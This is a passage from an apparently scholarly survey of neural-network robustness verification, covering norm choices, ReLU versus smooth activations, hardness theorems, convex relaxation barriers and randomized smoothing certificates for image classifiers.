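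These counts depend on which papers Meng and colleagues included. They noticed that most studies simplify the problem to fully connected networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units, and they limited their survey to such networks, so it can't show how often researchers verify other kinds. They also found papers by following citations from earlier surveys, which favours groups that cite one another. Their list contains no randomized smoothing, whose best-developed certificates are for l2. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They put the early verifier Reluplex under fixed regions, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to check how an aircraft collision-avoidance network behaves within a distance of 0.018 from each of five inputs.

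Li and colleagues include smoothing and sort by method instead of by paper. The table gives part of their classification. "Looser" means that the method's certificates for that norm are valid but weaker than those from other methods. Semidefinite programming is a relaxation that uses quadratic constraints and takes far longer to solve than linear bounds. Curvature bounds limit how quickly the slope of the network's output can change.

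| Method | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | yes | yes | no | ReLU |
| Linear programs, linear bounds, IBP | yes | looser | looser | mainly ReLU, with extensions |
| Semidefinite programming | yes | no | no | mainly ReLU, with extensions |
| Curvature bounds | no | yes | no | smooth activations only |
| Randomized smoothing | looser or no | most variants | some variants | smoothed classifiers |

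L-infinity balls and ReLU networks therefore dominate among deterministic verifiers, especially complete ones, but not across all certificates. Curvature bounds, for example, require activation functions with a nonzero second derivative, which rules out ReLU.

A verifier may nominally support a type of network and still fail to run on it. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per network, an l-infinity radius of 0.012 and an hour for each attempt. All eight accept ReLU networks. Four accept the sigmoid and three accept tanh, but one of those three returned errors on the tanh networks and solved none of the problems.

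Smooth units are not necessarily harder to verify than ReLUs. On MNIST, the verifier VeriNet settled 97% of the sigmoid problems and 93% of the tanh problems, but only 72% of the ReLU problems. But many of the ReLU networks have no sigmoid or tanh counterpart, so sigmoid units may not be easier either. On CIFAR-10, VeriNet settled none of the 1,200 sigmoid and tanh problems, while α,β-CROWN settled 1,035. About 93% of those answers were counterexamples, which are usually much easier to produce than proofs.

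### A norm inherited from attacks

Researchers first measured adversarial examples in l2. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who described them in 2013, used the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS to search for a small l2 change that altered the network's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues then replaced the search with a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. Carlini and Wagner point out that, unlike the earlier attack, this one is optimised for l-infinity and designed for speed rather than for finding the closest adversarial example.

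Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the norm from image precision. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not change when every value changes by less than that. This supports l-infinity in particular because rounding acts on each value separately, so the images that round to the same 8-bit file form a box that extends half a step in each direction.

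However, the argument only supports radii of about one step. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST networks at a radius of 0.25, which is about 64 steps. They justified this radius by noting that people can still read the digits after such changes. For CIFAR-10, they used a radius of 0.1 on rescaled images, which 8-bit precision does not justify either.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues then trained networks to resist l-infinity attacks of size 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the MNIST network the state of the art and note that nobody had broken it within the l-infinity rules, despite many attempts. Anyone who wanted to compare a new defence with it had to use the same norm and radius. These radii have stayed in use, and König lists a training radius of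 0.1, 0.3, 2/255 or 8/255 for 29 of his 79 networks.

Meng and colleagues attribute the popularity of l-infinity in verification to this inheritance, since the norm matches the $\varepsilon$ of the sign-of-the-gradient attack. The dates in their table fit this explanation. A box was as convenient in 2010 as in 2018, so convenience alone can't explain why l-infinity spread when it did. The shift toward image classifiers probably also contributed, since some early verifiers, including Reluplex, were built for aircraft controllers.

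### What the shape of the ball contributes

A box is easy to describe to a solver. For an input with $n$ values, it takes $2n$ linear inequalities:

$$x_i - \varepsilon \;\le\; x'_i \;\le\; x_i + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The l1 ball also has flat sides, but $2^n$ of them. A solver avoids listing them by adding a variable $t_i$ for each input value and requiring $-t_i \le x'_i - x_i \le t_i$ and $\sum_i t_i \le \varepsilon$. The l2 ball is curved, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

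Reluplex accepts only linear constraints and ReLUs. Katz and colleagues state that it can handle any distance that can be written in those terms, and they name l1 and l-infinity. The absolute values in l1 can be written as $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. A solver of this type cannot express l2 exactly, because l2 is quadratic. Other exact solvers accept quadratic constraints or objectives, and Meng and colleagues list the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues under all three norms.

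Linear bounds do not need flat sides at all. These methods reduce the margin to a linear function $a^\top x' + d$ and then minimise it over the ball. For any norm with $p \ge 1$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} a^\top \delta \;=\; -\,\varepsilon\,\|a\|_q, \qquad \text{where } \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The norm with index $q$ is called the dual norm. The dual of l-infinity is l1, which gives the sum of absolute values from the previous section. The dual of l2 is l2 itself, and the dual of l1 is l-infinity. The worst change in an l2 ball moves the input directly against $a$, and the worst change in an l1 ball alters only the value with the largest coefficient.

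This formula can verify the earlier example with two inputs and two ReLU units for all three norms. The network's margin at $(0,0)$ was 2.5, and its hidden units received $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Both sums have coefficients of size 1, so in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ each sum ranges from $-u$ to $u$, where $u = \varepsilon\,\|(1,1)\|_q$. The upper line for each ReLU is then $h \le 0.5\,\hat h + 0.5\,u$. Adding the two lines gives $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + u$, and $x_1$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in all three balls. The margin is therefore at least $2.5 - \varepsilon - u$.

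| Ball | $u$ | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies every radius below | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | $2\varepsilon$ | $2.5 - 3\varepsilon$ | 0.833 | 1.25 |
| l2 | $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ | $2.5 - 2.414\,\varepsilon$ | 1.036 | 1.25 |
| l1 | $\varepsilon$ | $2.5 - 2\varepsilon$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The true limit is the same for all three balls, but the linear bounds are closest to it for l1 and furthest from it for l-infinity. One small network can't establish that l-infinity is harder in general, but it does show that the calculation is no more difficult for the other norms. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) gives linear bounds for general $\ell_p$ balls, though it still assumes ReLU units. Even IBP can start from an l2 ball, because the dual norm gives the exact range of each unit in the first layer.

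Fast attacks also exist for l2. *Parseval Networks* (2017) derives one-step attacks for both norms from the same linear problem, using the gradient's sign for l-infinity and the gradient itself for l2. Li and colleagues report that branch-and-bound verifiers that move from one linear region of the network to the next work better for l2, because they can exploit the geometry of its curved ball.

### Why exact methods need piecewise-linear units

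A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its input space divides into finitely many regions and the network is affine on each. The branch-and-bound splitting described earlier therefore terminates, because after finitely many splits only linear programs remain, and solving them gives an exact answer.

Splitting the input interval at zero makes a ReLU linear on each piece, but no finite number of splits does this for the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Between $z = 0$ and $z = 2$, the sigmoid rises up to 0.041 above the straight line joining its endpoints. Halving the interval reduces the largest gap to 0.007 on the left and 0.012 on the right, and more splits reduce it further.

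This matters less if the smallest margin is well away from zero, because enough cuts will then prove that it is positive, or a search will find an input where it is negative. But for a smooth network, no number of cuts known in advance guarantees an exact answer. If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the splitting may never settle the question.

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published the oldest verifier in the survey by Meng and colleagues. It already worked this way on sigmoid networks. It divides the sigmoid's input into pieces of length $p$. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the output rises by at most $p/4$ on each piece. If the solver finds a counterexample that doesn't hold for the real network, the verifier makes $p$ smaller and tries again.

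Exact encodings face the same obstacle. A sigmoid contains an exponential, which linear constraints with integer variables can only approximate. All eight works that Meng and colleagues classify as mixed-integer encodings support only ReLU. Three of the five works that use semidefinite programming support all three activations.

These exact methods require piecewise linear operations, and ReLU is only one of them. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, would also work. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, would too. Four of König's eight verifiers accept max pooling.

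Incomplete methods do not require ReLU, since two lines can also enclose a smooth curve. For tanh, CROWN draws tangents from the ends of the input interval and uses binary search to find where they touch the curve. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) still assumes ReLU, on the grounds that verification research uses it most, but says the method is also sound for tanh, sigmoid and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains its choice of ReLU only as "following many existing works".

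ReLU networks also dominate for a reason unrelated to verification. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that designers chose ReLUs because units that behave almost linearly are easier to train. By 2017, according to Katz and colleagues, ReLUs were very widely used in practice. People who wanted to verify real networks therefore had to start with ReLU networks.

### Shared networks and file formats

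Before 2020, each verifier had its own format for networks and properties. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the field then settled on two shared formats, ONNX for the network's weights and VNN-LIB for the property. A VNN-LIB property consists of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. An l-infinity ball around a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 linear constraints. An l1 ball written only in terms of the 3,072 input values would take $2^{3072}$, and an l2 ball can't be written exactly.

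The formats came too late to have caused the preference for l-infinity. Of the 20 works from 2018 and 2019 in the survey by Meng and colleagues, 18 already cover l-infinity. But the formats do make it easier to keep using l-infinity, and they can lead researchers to recast other problems in l-infinity terms. König notes that one benchmark in the 2022 verification competition concerned bias fields, which are smooth changes in brightness across an image, and that its designers had reduced them to a standard l-infinity property.

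The supply of trained networks has a similar effect. König took all 79 networks from public repositories, and 60 of them, including all 24 sigmoid and tanh networks, came from the repository of one verifier, ERAN. König studied only l-infinity because many networks are publicly available for it and many verifiers support it without modification. These are sensible reasons for a benchmark study, but they also mean that the next study will have even more l-infinity results to compare with. Even with a shared format, ONNX, many of the verifiers failed on networks that they should in principle have accepted.

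A complete verifier that ends by solving linear programs therefore needs only piecewise-linear units and a region with flat sides. A ReLU network in an l-infinity ball meets both conditions, but so does a leaky ReLU network in an l1 ball. The preference for l-infinity among linear-bound methods, the standard radii, and the restriction of many incomplete methods to ReLU are mostly matters of habit.

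### The objection to norm balls as a threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined the threat model that most defence papers had adopted. They found that well over fifty papers used the same "standard rules", under which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most $\varepsilon$ in some $\ell_p$ norm. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found none.

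The attackers that Gilmer and colleagues could identify have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep the match watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen. A spammer can compose an image from nothing. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Defence papers most often cited the example of a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that it would be easier to knock the sign over, and that cars must cope with fallen signs anyway.

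They also argue that $\ell_p$ distance is a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting a photograph by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but for most images it is a large change in every $\ell_p$ norm. A radius large enough to include the shifted image would also include images that look plainly different.

To test the point, they attacked Madry's MNIST network with changes that left the digit readable but ignored the l-infinity limit. Altering only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle took a median of six attempts to cause an error and required no knowledge of the network. These results do not contradict the network's robustness at radius 0.3, because the altered images lie far outside the ball. A ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

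In the simplest attack in the paper, the attacker submits unaltered images until the network misclassifies one. Many defences make this easier because they increase the error rate on unaltered images. The same applies to certified networks. The CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier, with 65.08% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, misclassifies 20.79% of unaltered test images, so an attacker with no other restriction would need about five attempts on average.

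Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, recorded his disagreement with part of this in the text. He argues that the test set does not represent the conditions a system meets in use, and that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The sign-of-the-gradient attack reaches only a tiny share of all possible inputs, but it finds an error almost every time on most undefended networks. He would weight accuracy on the test set and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one of the paper's comparisons, choosing the defended network over the undefended one makes sense only if attackers who follow the stated rules are present at least 7.1% of the time.

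Another defence of the norm ball is that it makes evaluation possible. Nobody can label every image an attacker might produce, but inside a small ball every point can take the label of the image at its centre. *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018), a set of slides, describes the broad definition of an adversarial example, any input made to fool a network, as correct but hard to formalise, and the norm-ball definition as incomplete but easy to formalise. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) likewise recommends keeping the two purposes in its title apart, since a problem can be worth studying without describing an attack that anyone expects.

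Gilmer and colleagues accept that small perturbations can be a subject for basic research. They report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the $\ell_p$ problem as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to others. Gilmer and colleagues judge that this had not happened by 2018, because the best defences trained directly on the $\ell_p$ measure and did not seem to resist other kinds of attack. They also complain that researchers kept reporting robustness that later attacks disproved, and they count 18 defences for which this happened. A sound certificate prevents such reversals, but only for attackers who stay inside the ball.

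## Theorems: the limits of exact proofs, relaxations and smoothing

Complete verifiers can take exponential time, faster ones fail to certify some inputs that are robust, and randomized smoothing works best for l2. Several theorems show which of these limitations no future method can avoid, but each theorem relies on assumptions that a particular network may not meet.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

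NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for all of them, and most researchers believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

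Katz and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region makes a ReLU network produce an output in a given set. They translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause has three conditions, at least one of which must hold, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables satisfies every clause.

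Take the clause "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU is enough to evaluate it:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - (1-b) - c\big) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c).$$

Only the assignment $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=0$ violates the clause. For that assignment, the ReLU's input is 1, so $y = 0$. For every other assignment, the input is zero or less, so $y = 1$, no matter how many of the three conditions hold. A network with one such unit per clause can add up the values of $y$, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the assignment satisfies them all.

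However, a network also accepts fractions. If every variable is 1/2, each clause unit receives −1/2 and every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. The encoding therefore has to force the inputs to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added units for this purpose, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that those units accept every value between 0 and 1. Their repair uses $|x - \tfrac12|$, which two ReLUs can compute and which reaches its maximum on this interval only at 0 and 1. For the single clause above, the repaired network has one hidden layer with seven ReLUs:

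$$g(a,b,c) = |a-\tfrac12| + |b-\tfrac12| + |c-\tfrac12| - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c).$$

Let the margin be $1.5 - g$, and let each input range from 0 to 1. The inputs then form the l-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The margin is 1.5 at the center, 1 at the violating assignment $(0,1,0)$, and 0 at $(1,1,0)$, which satisfies the clause. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the satisfying assignments. A formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses gives a network of the same kind with $2n+m$ ReLUs, which has a certificate if and only if the formula cannot be satisfied. A polynomial-time complete verifier for l-infinity balls would therefore solve 3-SAT, even if it handled only networks with one hidden layer.

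Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays hard when every weight and offset is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. They also corrected the argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and checking it, but had not shown that a counterexample with reasonably few digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, and a linear program settles the rest in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. The same is true for large networks with few unstable units, since stable units need no guess.

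The theorem also helps explain why certificates are harder to check than counterexamples. A counterexample is a short proof that the network is not robust, while a certificate has to prove that no counterexample exists. Some robust networks have no short certificate in any format, unless every "no" answer to an NP question has a short proof, which most researchers doubt.

### Few inputs, approximate answers and noisy weights

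Exact verification can remain hard even when a network has few inputs. A network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ units per hidden layer has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear regions, so a verifier can list them and solve a linear program in each. With one hidden layer of 1,000 units and five inputs, that bound is $10^{15}$. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this method is close to the best possible. If 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables (the exponential time hypothesis), the running time of any general method has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to $d$. With enough layers, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

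Froese and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a network's largest output within any constant factor, unless P = NP. Such an approximation would reveal whether the maximum is zero or positive, which is already hard to decide. Their theorem applies to relative error and doesn't limit how small the absolute error can be.

A verifier could instead compute a certified radius that is guaranteed to be within some factor of the true one. Weng and colleagues proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor better than about $\ln n$ for the l1 radius of a network with $n$ hidden units. For 10,000 units, $\ln n$ is about 9.

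The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. Each network input stands for one set, and raising it from 0 to 1 chooses that set. The network's answer changes only when the chosen sets cover the whole list, so the smallest l1 change that alters the answer is essentially the size of the smallest cover. The construction includes units that take the maximum or minimum of many values. Building those from ReLUs takes additional units, so the constant in front of $\ln n$ may be smaller for a pure ReLU network.

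This argument does not apply to l-infinity, where raising every input by the same amount is no larger a perturbation than raising just one by that amount. The theorem also concerns only the worst case, so a fast method may come much closer on ordinary networks.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proved that adding small random noise to a network's weights does not guarantee that exact verification takes polynomial time on average. The difficulty is therefore not limited to networks whose weights line up exactly. The simplex method for linear programming does have such a guarantee. It can take exponential time on specially built problems, but Spielman and Teng proved in 2004 that it takes polynomial time on average once small random noise is added to the problem's numbers.

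In his model, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight and offset then receives independent Gaussian noise. He showed that if a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial time on average over the noise for every network the adversary might choose, randomised algorithms could solve all NP problems in polynomial time. The result already holds for one hidden layer and noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005.

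The proof needs a difference larger than the effect of the noise. Soltanalian uses a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. He encodes a formula of $m$ clauses with four ReLUs per clause, so that the network's largest output over the box is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. The maxima for the two kinds of formula therefore differ by at least $m/30$, and a threshold halfway between them is $m/60 \approx 0.017m$ from each. The combined effect of noise on all the weights also grows with $m$, but he bounds its average at about $0.009m$. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is therefore at most $e^{-m/8}$.

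Soltanalian notes that his theorem does not rule out polynomial-time verifiers for networks with few unstable units, a fixed number of inputs, or large margins produced by training. The adversary also chooses the original network, so the theorem does not predict how long verifiers take on trained networks.

### Why verifiers often succeed anyway

These results all show that any fast exact verifier fails on some networks, and the networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles. In the 3-SAT network above, every ReLU is unstable, and the smallest margin is exactly zero whenever the formula can be satisfied. Even a slightly loose bound is then useless, and the verifier may have to split on every ReLU.

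Trained networks can be much easier to verify. The MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified exactly had few unstable units. For an aircraft controller with 300 ReLUs, *Reluplex* reports that the depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300. If the true margin is far from zero, loose bounds are enough to finish most branches early. If a network is not robust, an attack may find a counterexample within seconds, without an exhaustive search.

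Whether an exact solver finishes in practice depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran an exact solver for up to an hour per image on a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. With ordinary training and a radius of 0.05, the solver left about 41% of the test images undecided. When they trained the same architecture for verification, the solver settled every image, even at radius 0.4. An exact solver can therefore leave many images undecided after an hour each, even on a network that has only 200 ReLUs and wasn't designed to be hard to verify.

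### The convex barrier

Incomplete verifiers avoid exponential time by using relaxations, and most relax each ReLU separately. Salman and colleagues proved that no method of this kind can give a tighter bound than the linear program that replaces every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation. This limit applies to IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly.

The limit also applies to verifiers based on duality. These keep the ReLUs exact and use multipliers to penalize violations of the network's equations. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and the verifier searches for the choice that gives the highest one. Salman and colleagues proved that this best bound equals that of the triangle program, even though the method never replaces a ReLU with a triangle. Their theorem assumes that each unit acts only on its own input, and it takes the bounds on the hidden units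 as given. The second assumption explains how α-CROWN can beat a typical linear program by re-tuning those hidden bounds for each margin.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" measures the effect of this limit by solving the full triangle program on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For one attack-trained MNIST network at radius 0.1, a fast method failed to certify 71% of the test images, and the full program failed to certify 62%. An exact solver showed that at most 34% of the images were vulnerable or misclassified. Most of the shortfall therefore came from relaxing units separately, not from the fast method's shortcuts.

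Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or against attacks, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful perturbation PGD found. On CIFAR-10, the factor was 1.5 to 2. Since PGD can miss closer adversarial examples, the true gap may be smaller. Li and colleagues give the same range of 1.5 to 5 as a gap to complete verifiers, although Salman and colleagues measured it against PGD.

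The barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a given network, but training can still produce networks for which the triangle relaxation is nearly exact. For an MNIST network trained for verification at radius 0.1, the full program left 17.2% of the images uncertified, while an exact verifier would have left 14.5%.

### Past the barrier, and the next one

The triangle loses information at two points, and a verifier can recover some at either. One is the weighted sum that a unit receives. Consider $\max(x,y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle uses only the difference $x-y$, which ranges from −1 to 1, and its upper line gives a bound of 1.5 at $x = y = 1$, although the true maximum is 1. The ReLU's output also cannot exceed $1-y$, and adding this inequality gives the exact bound, since $y + (1-y) = 1$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020)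 derives such inequalities from a unit's separate inputs. Its fast algorithm proved more than the strongest method that uses triangles alone.

The other loss comes from treating the units of a layer separately. Multi-neuron relaxations enclose the joint values of several units in one convex set. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the joint set satisfies $h_1 + h_2 \le 2$, which the separate triangles do not imply.

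Multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier of their own. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, considered the tightest possible relaxation that still handles one layer at a time, with all the units of that layer taken jointly. They showed that it can fail even on a small network. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

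$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$
$$f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|.$$

The corner $(-1,-1)$ gives $u = (2,0)$, and $(-1,1)$ gives $u = (0,2)$. No input gives $u = (1,1)$, because when both units are positive their sum is $-2x_1 - 1$, which is at most 1. The smallest value of $f$ is therefore 1. But $(1,1)$ lies halfway between $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so every convex set that contains those two points also contains $(1,1)$, where $f$ is zero. Therefore, no relaxation that passes a convex set from layer to layer can prove that $f$ is positive.

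Mao and colleagues proved that the relaxation error can be arbitrarily large. They extended the result to relaxations that span any fixed number of layers, and to sigmoid and tanh networks. A relaxation of the whole network would be exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

They also found that exactness can be recovered either by splitting the input region into convex pieces, as branch and bound does, or by rewriting the network with additional ReLUs that leave its function unchanged but carry information forward to later layers. A polynomial number of added ReLUs is enough. This doesn't contradict NP-completeness, because computing the tightest joint relaxation of many units can itself take exponential time.

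Relaxations that constrain products of two units' values can also be tighter than the triangle relaxation. Semidefinite programs constrain all such products together, which makes them tight but slow. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) adds only selected products to the triangle program, each constrained by the squares of its two factors. If the bounds on the hidden units stay the same, adding a product can tighten the result but never loosen it. The method also applies the slower relaxations only to rival classes that faster methods have not ruled out. On a fully connected MNIST network, it matched the certified accuracy of a semidefinite verifier in up to 86% less time.

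### What interval bounds can represent

The barrier theorems concern the best bound for a fixed network, while other theorems start with a function and concern finding a network that computes it and is also easy to bound. The latter matter for training because it can lead to any of many networks that behave alike.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) gave the first such result for IBP, and it was encouraging. It proves that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every error tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function within that tolerance and has nearly exact IBP bounds on every box. So if a robust classifier with some margin exists, there is also a ReLU network that approximates it and that IBP can certify. The theorem doesn't show that the network is of practical size or that training will find it.

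Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2022) that no ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has exact IBP bounds on every interval. For example, take the obvious network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When $x$ runs from −1 to 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so IBP gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive together, which IBP does not account for. The paper also proves that for any network that classifies just three points, IBP cannot prove some true robustness statement about those points. This is compatible with the approximation theorem because the statement here may depend on the network, whereas the approximation theorem fixes the function and the error before choosing a network.

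*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same question for tighter relaxations. The table gives its results for continuous piecewise-linear functions of one input. "Yes" means every function of that type has a network on which the method is exact for all intervals.

| Method | Functions that never fall, or never rise | Convex functions | All functions |
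|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangles | yes | yes | left open |
| Multi-neuron relaxations | yes | yes | yes |

The triangle relaxation is exact for $|x|$ on the interval from −1 to 1 because its two upper lines, $0.5x + 0.5$ and $-0.5x + 0.5$, add up to 1.

With two or more inputs, the advantage of the triangle over IBP largely disappears. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes $\max(x,y)$ has a triangle relaxation that is exact on every box. Yet the function's exact range on a box is easy to find by evaluating it at two corners, because $\max(x,y)$ never falls when either input rises. Multi-neuron relaxations do better here too. Mao and colleagues showed that every continuous piecewise-linear function, with any number of inputs, has a network on which some layer-by-layer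 multi-neuron relaxation is exact.

These impossibility results concern bounds that are exact on every box, but a certificate only needs a positive lower bound on the margin over a single box. So the results don't prove that IBP or the triangle relaxation must reduce a classifier's accuracy. The approximation theorem suggests that much of the accuracy lost in certified training comes from limited network size and the difficulty of finding good weights.

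### The smoothing certificate

Randomized smoothing avoids relaxations altogether, because it uses only the frequencies of the network's answers under noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every value. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within an l2 radius of

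$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. If nothing is known about the other classes, $p_B$ is $1 - p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced the observed frequencies. That network divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, because no other boundary makes the top class lose probability faster as the input moves. The formula gives the distance at which this network's top class stops being the most probable. No larger radius can be proved from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The theorem assumes nothing about the network's size, layers or activation functions.

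An l-infinity certificate follows from geometry. The corners of a box of radius $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions lie at an l2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ from its centre, so an l2 radius of $R$ guarantees an l-infinity radius of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{R}{\sqrt d}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and its square root is about 55.4, so an l-infinity certificate at 8/255 needs an l2 radius of about 1.74. A given l2 radius guarantees a smaller l-infinity radius for larger images. An ImageNet image, at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, has 150,528 values, so an l2 radius of 1 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 0.66/255. This is less than one 8-bit step, so the l-infinity box contains no 8-bit image except the original.

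More noise gives a larger radius but also obscures the image. With 100,000 samples and an error probability of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote proves only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\,\sigma$. A certificate at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore needs noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46, or 116 of the 255 brightness steps. The same certificate on ImageNet needs a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

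### The dimension barrier for smoothing

Gaussian noise suits the l2 ball. Three papers from 2020, each under different assumptions, largely ruled out the possibility that another kind of noise would suit the l-infinity ball better.

- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution but require the certificate to work for every possible network. For a fixed lead of the top class over the runner-up, the noise in 99% of the values must then have a standard deviation of at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.
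- Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every value. For a broad class of such distributions, the largest l-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
- Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, allow any noise but assume that the certificate uses only the frequencies of the labels. When $d$ is large, no such method reaches useful certified accuracy at l-infinity radii above a constant times $1/\sqrt d$.

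The common difficulty is that the noise has to mask a move from the centre of the box to any corner, and the corners get further from the centre as the number of input values grows.

All three results concern certificates that treat the network as a black box. A method that also examines the weights could prove more, and a smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond the radius certified from the frequencies. The theorems do not apply to IBP or the other deterministic methods.

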